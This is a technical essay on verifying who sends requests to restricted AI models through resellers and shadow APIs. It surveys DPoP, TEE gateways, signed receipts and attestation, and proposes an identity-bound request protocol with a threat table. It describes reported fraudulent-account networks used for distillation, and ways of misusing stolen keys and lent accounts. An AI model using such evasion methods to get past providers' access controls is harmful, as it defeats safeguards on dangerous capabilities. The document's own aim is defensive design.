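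*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls *shadow APIs*, services that use their own credentials to sell access in countries where the provider doesn't, without disclosing where the access comes from. The researchers searched the code published with papers from two AI conferences held in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a model API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then looked for other projects that used the same services, and eventually found 17 shadow APIs and 187 research papers that used them.

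Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the paper was written. A provider that wanted to hold such a reseller responsible for its customers would first have to find out who the reseller was.

Some shadow APIs may not sell the model they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections from three of the services by comparing their answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. Such tests can be wrong, but the result gives a provider little reason to rely on what these resellers say about their customers.

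Access through a reseller can also be cheap. When Wu and colleagues enlarged their sample of relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, they added only services that let people register themselves and start with a deposit of $15 or less. Customers could pay by credit card or PayPal, which gives the relay some idea of who they are, but the payment details stay with the relay.

The providers' own figures cover accounts they consider fraudulent. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of unauthorized *distillation*, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, says the three companies obtained more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges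 to MiniMax. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and also served unrelated customers.

These are Anthropic's own counts, and Fortune (2026) reports them as allegations. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly complained to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' answers.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, some of the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. This kind of detection can work without identity documents, but it relies on patterns, so a single dangerous request from an unapproved person would be much harder to spot. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says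 people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

### Stolen keys, lent accounts and honest resellers

An identity check at sign-up protects a restricted model only if the person who passed it also sends the requests. Someone else may be sending them if a key is stolen, an account is lent or an honest reseller has unknown customers, and in each case the provider still sees a valid API key.

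Suppose the provider also asked for a fresh proof at the start of each session. The researcher's security key would sign a nonce, and her API key would then work for an hour.

This would stop most uses of a stolen API key. A thief who copied the key from a server couldn't sign the nonce, so he couldn't open a session. He could still use the key during a session the researcher had opened, unless the provider also tied the session to her connection. If she ran a program overnight, she would have to get up every hour to touch the security key. The provider could allow her a twelve-hour session, but that would also give a thief more time to use the API key.

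Okta, which sells login systems, recommends replacing permanent API keys with tokens that expire quickly. The software gets each token by presenting an ID and a secret. A leaked token is useful only briefly, but a thief who copies the secret can keep requesting new tokens. A fresh proof from a security key avoids this weakness because the secret stays inside the key.

The fresh proof doesn't stop the researcher from lending out her account, since she can lend the security key too. Lending the security key is less convenient than sending someone an API key once, and she could lose her own approval if the provider finds out. But a borrower who needs only one session can still get one.

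The proof doesn't help against accounts opened under false names either, because whoever opened the account has the security key, so the identity check has to catch them. A limit of one account per person would make large networks harder to run, since a reseller with 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people who could pass the check. Requiring physical security keys would add less, because one key can hold credentials for many accounts, and its attestation usually doesn't identify the individual key.

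An honest reseller is a different case, because it may never have claimed to know who its customers are. If the reseller answered the nonce itself, the provider would learn only that the reseller was online. The customer has to answer it, using a credential that a validation party has already linked to her identity.

Only customers who wanted a restricted model would need to prove who they were, so a service with 10 million users wouldn't have to check every user's identity. The customers' proofs would still travel through the reseller's server, so the provider would need a way to tell which request each proof belonged to.

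## Carrying a user's credential through an untrusted gateway, 2023 to 2026

A provider can tell which request a proof belongs to if the user signs the two together. An internet standard has offered a limited version of this since 2023, but it assumes that the user's software connects directly to the service. In 2026, researchers designed protocols for gateways, mostly to protect the user from the gateway rather than to identify the user to the provider.

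### Tokens that work only with a key

Many services use OAuth, a system in which a login service gives a program an *access token* to show to other services. An ordinary access token is a bearer credential, like an API key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe a way to bind the token to a key:

1. The researcher's software makes a key pair and asks the login service for a token. It signs this request with the private key, sk.
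2. The login service issues a token T and links it to the public key.
3. For every request to the provider, the software makes a new proof, p = Sign(sk, (a, j, t, H(T), n)). Here a is the request's type and address, j is a random number that the software never reuses, and t is the time. The provider can also require a nonce of its own, n.
4. The provider checks the signature, confirms that the key is the one linked to T, and compares the other values with the request it received.

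A gateway that copies only the token T can't use it, because it can't sign new proofs. If it also copies the proof p, it can resend both to the same address until the proof expires. Fett and colleagues recommend accepting a proof for only seconds or minutes. The provider can also record the proof's number j and refuse a second copy, although this may not be feasible if several servers share an address but not a list of used numbers.

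Unlike j, the nonce n can be used for many requests, until the provider sends a new one. It is meant to prevent people from making proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs with future dates on a bank computer and copies them to another machine, which gets around the bank's audit controls. The clockless smart cards of 1990 had the same weakness. An unpredictable nonce fixes it, but the standard makes the nonce optional.

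The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the researcher's prompt. If her software sends all its prompts to one address, a proof made for a harmless prompt is also valid for a dangerous one. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the scheme simple and relied on the encrypted connection to protect it. That works if the connection runs from the researcher to the provider, but hers ends at the gateway. The standard allows extensions that sign more of the request.

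The provider would reject her proof anyway. Her software connects to the gateway, so it signs the gateway's address, but the provider expects its own. This is intentional, because one aim of the standard is to stop a dishonest service from using a customer's token at another service. If her software signed the provider's address instead, the gateway could forward the proof, but it could also attach it to a prompt of its own.

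A valid proof shows only that the sender has the key. Fett and colleagues state that DPoP is not a way to authenticate the client, so the login service has to establish who the researcher is.

*When API Keys Leak*, by Lee, Lim and Yoon, puts the DPoP check at a gateway that the user's organisation runs. It addresses the risk that programmers accidentally publish a provider's API key inside packaged software. Only the gateway has the API key, and a separate key service keeps each program's private key and signs the program's proofs. The gateway checks the proof, adds the API key and forwards the request. Signing and checking took about 0.9 milliseconds per request, or about 6 with the trip to the key service, compared with about 50 for a basic call to Hugging Face, the AI platform used in the test.

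Someone who finds the published software gets neither key. But the gateway doesn't pass the proof on to the provider, which receives the same API key no matter who sent the request. This is fine for a company that trusts its own gateway, but a dishonest reseller could skip the check.

### Credentials that the gateway can't open

Wang and Tian reduce the trust that customers need to place in a reseller by splitting its gateway in two. The reseller's ordinary systems manage accounts and forward encrypted traffic. A program inside a TEE opens the requests, picks a model provider and calls it. The program needs an API key for this, and the key's owner can supply one without showing it to the reseller:

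1. The owner sends the program a fresh challenge and checks its attestation evidence, which includes the program's public key.
2. The owner encrypts the API key, together with some version numbers, so that only this program can open it.
3. The reseller's systems forward the sealed packet. They can delay or delete it but can't read it.
4. The program opens the packet, checks the version numbers, tests the API key with the provider and starts using it.

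The version numbers prevent the reseller from replaying an old packet to a running program to restore a key the owner has replaced. The program keeps the API key only in memory, so the owner has to send it again after a restart. If the reseller moves its customers to a new copy of the program, the old copy may keep running with the key still in it. To be sure that nobody can use the key, the owner has to cancel it with the provider.

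The customer also encrypts her requests so that only the program can read them. She includes a *contract* that specifies which providers and models the program may use, and at what prices. For example, the contract might require the program to start with provider A and switch to provider B only if A times out. The reseller has its own policy, and the program does only what both the contract and the policy allow.

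When the answer is complete, the program signs a record of the providers it tried, the number of tokens the provider reported, the charge and a hash of the answer. The customer's software compares this record with the contract and with the answer it received. In one test, Wang and Tian removed the failed first attempt from a record to hide a switch to another provider, and the software rejected the record.

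This design would expose a reseller that inflated its token counts, as five of the gateways tested by Wu and colleagues did. But the reseller still controls the network, so it can influence which provider the program uses. For example, it could delay provider A until the program gives up on it. The reseller can also cut the connection before the signed record arrives, so Wang and Tian advise software to wait for the record before doing anything irreversible.

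The performance tests compared the protected gateway with an ordinary one on a single computer, using a simulated provider. With one request at a time, the protection added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish. Peak capacity fell from 13,500 requests a second to 10,650, or about 21%. The tests ran outside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so these figures exclude the overhead of the hardware protection.

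In a separate trial on Amazon's Nitro TEE, the system completed 30 live requests to a model labelled gpt-5.5. At the 95th percentile, checking the evidence took up to about 5 milliseconds and setting up the encrypted session took about 4. The requests typically took more than three seconds, so a customer would hardly notice the added delay. The trial shows that the parts work together, but 30 requests are too few to establish how reliable the system would be with thousands of customers.

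Wang and Tian also put recognisable strings into a prompt, an answer and an API key, then searched for them in the data accessible to the reseller's systems. An ordinary gateway exposed all three strings, and the protected one exposed none.

All the evidence in this design goes to the customer or the owner of the API key. The provider still receives only an ordinary API key, and the reseller's systems control which customers may log in. A dishonest reseller that can't steal the researcher's API key might therefore still let a stranger send requests with it.

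### Signed statements about requests and answers

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a lighter method that doesn't require a TEE. The provider adds a signed statement to each answer, containing hashes of the customer's request and the answer. The customer's software computes both hashes itself. If a gateway has changed the request or the answer, at least one hash won't match.

Some changes are legitimate. A company's server might add safety instructions to every prompt, for example. AEX allows this if each intermediary signs a receipt for its change. Suppose the researcher sends request q₀, her employer's server turns it into q₁, and the gateway turns that into q₂:

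| Signer | Signed statement |
|---|---|
| Employer's server | H(q₀) became H(q₁) |
| Gateway | H(q₁) became H(q₂) |
| Provider | The customer's request H(q₀), changed to H(q₂), led to an answer with this hash |

The researcher's software checks that each receipt starts where the previous one ended and that she trusts every signer. It receives only hashes of the changed requests, so it can't check whether the changes were reasonable. Intermediaries that edit the answer sign similar receipts.

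Models often send long answers in pieces, so a gateway could drop or reorder some of them. AEX links the pieces in a chain that starts with c₀, a hash of the hashes of the original and changed requests. For each piece oᵢ, the provider computes cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(i, oᵢ)), and it signs the last value. If the gateway drops the fifth piece, the customer's software gets a different value from that point on, and the signature doesn't match. The provider can also sign values along the way, so that the customer can rely on the first part of an answer if the connection breaks. It can't do this if an intermediary has edited the answer.

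The customer can add a random nonce to her request so that someone who obtains the hash of a short prompt can't find the prompt by hashing likely ones. Wang and Tian acknowledge that the public hashes in their records allow the same kind of guessing.

Guan tested AEX with a simulated provider on one computer, and all 100 measured runs passed verification. Median verification time was 0.5 milliseconds for a simple answer and 1.5 milliseconds for a streamed answer that an intermediary had edited. These results are weak evidence of performance over the internet or with a real model.

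AEX also depends on who signs. A dishonest reseller could sign its own answers, and the valid signatures would show only that the reseller had signed them. AEX can protect customers from resellers only if the provider itself adopts it. Even then, the provider's signature doesn't prove which model produced the answer or whether the provider added hidden instructions.

Like Wang and Tian's records, these statements mainly help the customer check the path her request took. She doesn't sign the request, and anyone can compute its hash, so if the gateway made up a request in her name, the provider would sign an accurate statement about it. With both systems in place, she could be confident that the right provider had answered her unaltered request, but the provider still wouldn't know who she was.

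### Fresh checks and signed passes

In Wang and Tian's design, customers check the gateway's evidence themselves. They could instead rely on an outside verifier, and the IETF's attestation architecture describes two ways to do this. In the *background-check model*, the verifier checks fresh evidence from the gateway when a customer connects. In the *passport model*, the gateway sends its evidence to the verifier beforehand and gets a signed pass to show customers.

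*Remote Attestation*, from the AI company Cohere, describes a commercial service that uses both. Cohere runs models inside TEEs and gives each customer a small program, the *proxy*, to run on their own systems. The proxy sends requests only to machines that pass the check.

| | Background check, on AMD processors | Passport, on Intel processors |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the machine a nonce | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority, Intel's checking service |
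| What the proxy receives | The evidence itself | A signed pass, valid for a few minutes |
| Who judges the evidence | The proxy, with help from NVIDIA for the AI chip | Intel Trust Authority |
| What happens if the verifier is offline | The proxy can't check the AI chip | Existing passes soon expire |

Both models tie the evidence to an encryption key made inside the TEE, so a host that copies a pass can't read the requests. But withdrawing approval from a software version with a security flaw takes effect more slowly with passes, because a machine running that version can keep using a valid pass until the pass expires.

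On Intel processors, the customer relies on Intel for both the chip and the check. Intel also offers evidence that its checking service runs unmodified software, but it comes from Intel's own SGX, so it helps against a rogue operator but not against Intel as a whole.

A validation party has the same choice when it checks people. It can challenge the researcher's security key at the start of every session, or give her a signed pass that lasts an hour. With a pass, she doesn't have to respond as often, and the validation party learns less about when she works. But if she loses her approval, the pass still works until it expires. DPoP combines the two approaches. Its token is a pass, and the signature on each request shows that the sender still has the key.

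Cohere's service, too, checks the machine for the customer. It doesn't tell the service who the customer's users are.

### A TEE that checks the user's permission

Gloria Z suggests using a TEE in the other direction. The program inside would accept a request only if it came with a signature from an *authorisation module*, which is software that decides who may use the model. It could also require a zero-knowledge proof from an outside identity checker that, for example, the user is old enough. Because this rule is part of the measured software, an auditor can verify that the program enforces it. Neither the auditor nor the provider has to match users' identities to their prompts.

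The essay mentions this only briefly and doesn't specify the messages. A signature that only meant "approved" could be replayed, so it should also cover a nonce and the request. The measurement has to include the authorisation module's public key, because a host that could replace it after startup could authorise anyone. The provider also has to refuse connections from any other program.

### A complete exchange

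The following illustrative protocol combines these parts. The researcher wants to send one request to a restricted model through the reseller's gateway, which runs an attested program like Wang and Tian's. A validation party has checked her passport and recorded her public key. The provider has the validation party's public key.

1. The researcher's laptop checks the program's attestation evidence and gets its session key, k. The provider does the same. The program uses k for all its customers while it runs, so k doesn't identify her.
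2. At 10:00:00 the validation party sends her laptop a random 128-bit nonce, n. It will accept an answer until 10:01:00.
3. The laptop takes her request q, which names the provider and the model, and adds a long random number r. It computes h = H(r, q).
4. She reads the request and touches her device, which returns s = Sign(sk, (n, h, k)).
5. The laptop encrypts q and r for the program. The gateway forwards them, and passes n, h, k and s to the validation party.
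6. The validation party checks s and crosses n off its list. It returns a signed approval v, which contains n, h, k, the name of the restricted model and the expiry time, but not the researcher's name.
7. The program sends q, r and v to the provider over a connection tied to k. The provider recomputes h, checks v and k, and makes sure that it hasn't seen n before. It then sends its answer to the program, which encrypts it for her laptop.

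The gateway has little chance of guessing n, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If the gateway holds her signature until 10:01:05, the validation party refuses it. If the gateway substitutes another prompt, h no longer matches. It also can't use the approval with an unmonitored program on the same server, because that program doesn't have the private key for k.

The random number r prevents the validation party from guessing a short prompt from its hash. The provider needs to store each nonce only until it expires. At 1,000 requests a second, that is 60,000 nonces, or just under 1 MB.

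An ordinary security key would work here if the validation party's website used H(n, h, k) as the login challenge. As before, the researcher would have to trust her laptop to show her the right request.

The program in the TEE could make the checks in step 7 for the provider, as Gloria Z suggests. The provider would then only need to verify the program, but a server owner who had extracted the chip's attestation key could imitate the program and admit anyone. If the provider checks v itself, the same owner can read prompts and alter answers but can't create an approval. A chip maker that colluded with the gateway would have the same powers as that owner.

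For software that runs overnight, the researcher could instead approve a session, with q containing limits, such as 500 requests to one model before 6 a.m., and a public key that her software had made for that night. The software would sign each request, much as in DPoP, but the signature would also cover the prompt. The provider would know that she had authorised the software, though not that she intended any particular request. An attacker who took over the software could use whatever remained of the 500 requests.

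Renting a server requires only a few changes:

- The request q becomes a description of the rental, with the dates and a hash of the software she wants to run.
- The session key k belongs to a small attested program on the rented server, which starts her software only if its hash matches.
- The cloud provider checks the approval, and the validation party asks her for a new signature every day.

Kruger and Georg (2026) built something close to this version in *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens*. In their system, people pool private data in an SGX enclave and sell single-use tokens, each of which lets one approved program run on the data. When a buyer redeems a token, the Solana blockchain records the redemption and destroys the token. A service called an *oracle* then notifies the enclave, which checks the program's hash and runs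 it.

The system has only one oracle, with a role like the validation party's, so a dishonest oracle could presumably report a token that nobody had redeemed. The tokens don't identify anyone, because people can trade them. Kruger and Georg call their system a proof of concept and leave measuring its performance to future work.

### Who could cheat

None of these works builds or measures the whole exchange. Lee and colleagues timed signatures on individual requests, while Wang and Tian timed an attested gateway. Their figures suggest that the computation would take a few milliseconds, much less time than the researcher needs to read her request and touch a key. But the two studies used different machines, and neither system includes a separate validation party that vouches for a person to the provider.

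In this scheme the provider sees only the approval v, so the validation party can approve anyone by itself, whereas the 1999 verification server needed the host's help to produce a false order. An auditor could require the validation party to keep the user's signature s for every approval, but that party could still register an invented user.

The validation party and the provider both see n, which lets them match their records. A blind signature on v would prevent this, but the validation party couldn't see the expiry time it was signing, so it would have to enforce the 60-second limit another way, such as by changing its signing key every minute.

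The table assumes that the provider checks v itself and that nobody has broken into the TEE or an honest researcher's laptop.

| Who cheats | What they could forge | What they could learn | What they could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Approval of a stranger's request, if she signs it as her own, as with a lent account | Nothing new | Her own requests |
| Gateway | Nothing | Her account with the reseller, and the time and size of each request | Any request or answer |
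| Validation party | Approvals for people it never checked | When she works and through which gateway, but not her prompts | Any approval |
| Provider | Answers, for example from a cheaper model | Her prompts, but not her name unless a prompt reveals it | Any request or answer |
| Researcher and gateway | The same as the researcher alone, because she has to sign every request or session | Nothing new about other users' prompts | Any request or answer |
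| Researcher and validation party | An approval under a false name, or for work she isn't qualified to do | Nothing about other users' prompts | Any approval |
| Researcher and provider | No approvals, but the provider can let her in without one | Nothing new about who the other users are | Any request or answer |
| Gateway and validation party | Approvals for any of the gateway's customers | Her legal name, with the time and size of each request | Everything |
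| Gateway and provider | Answers, but not approvals | Her reseller account matched to her prompts, from the timing | Everything |
| Validation party and provider | Approvals and answers, but not her signature | Her passport details matched to every prompt | Everything |
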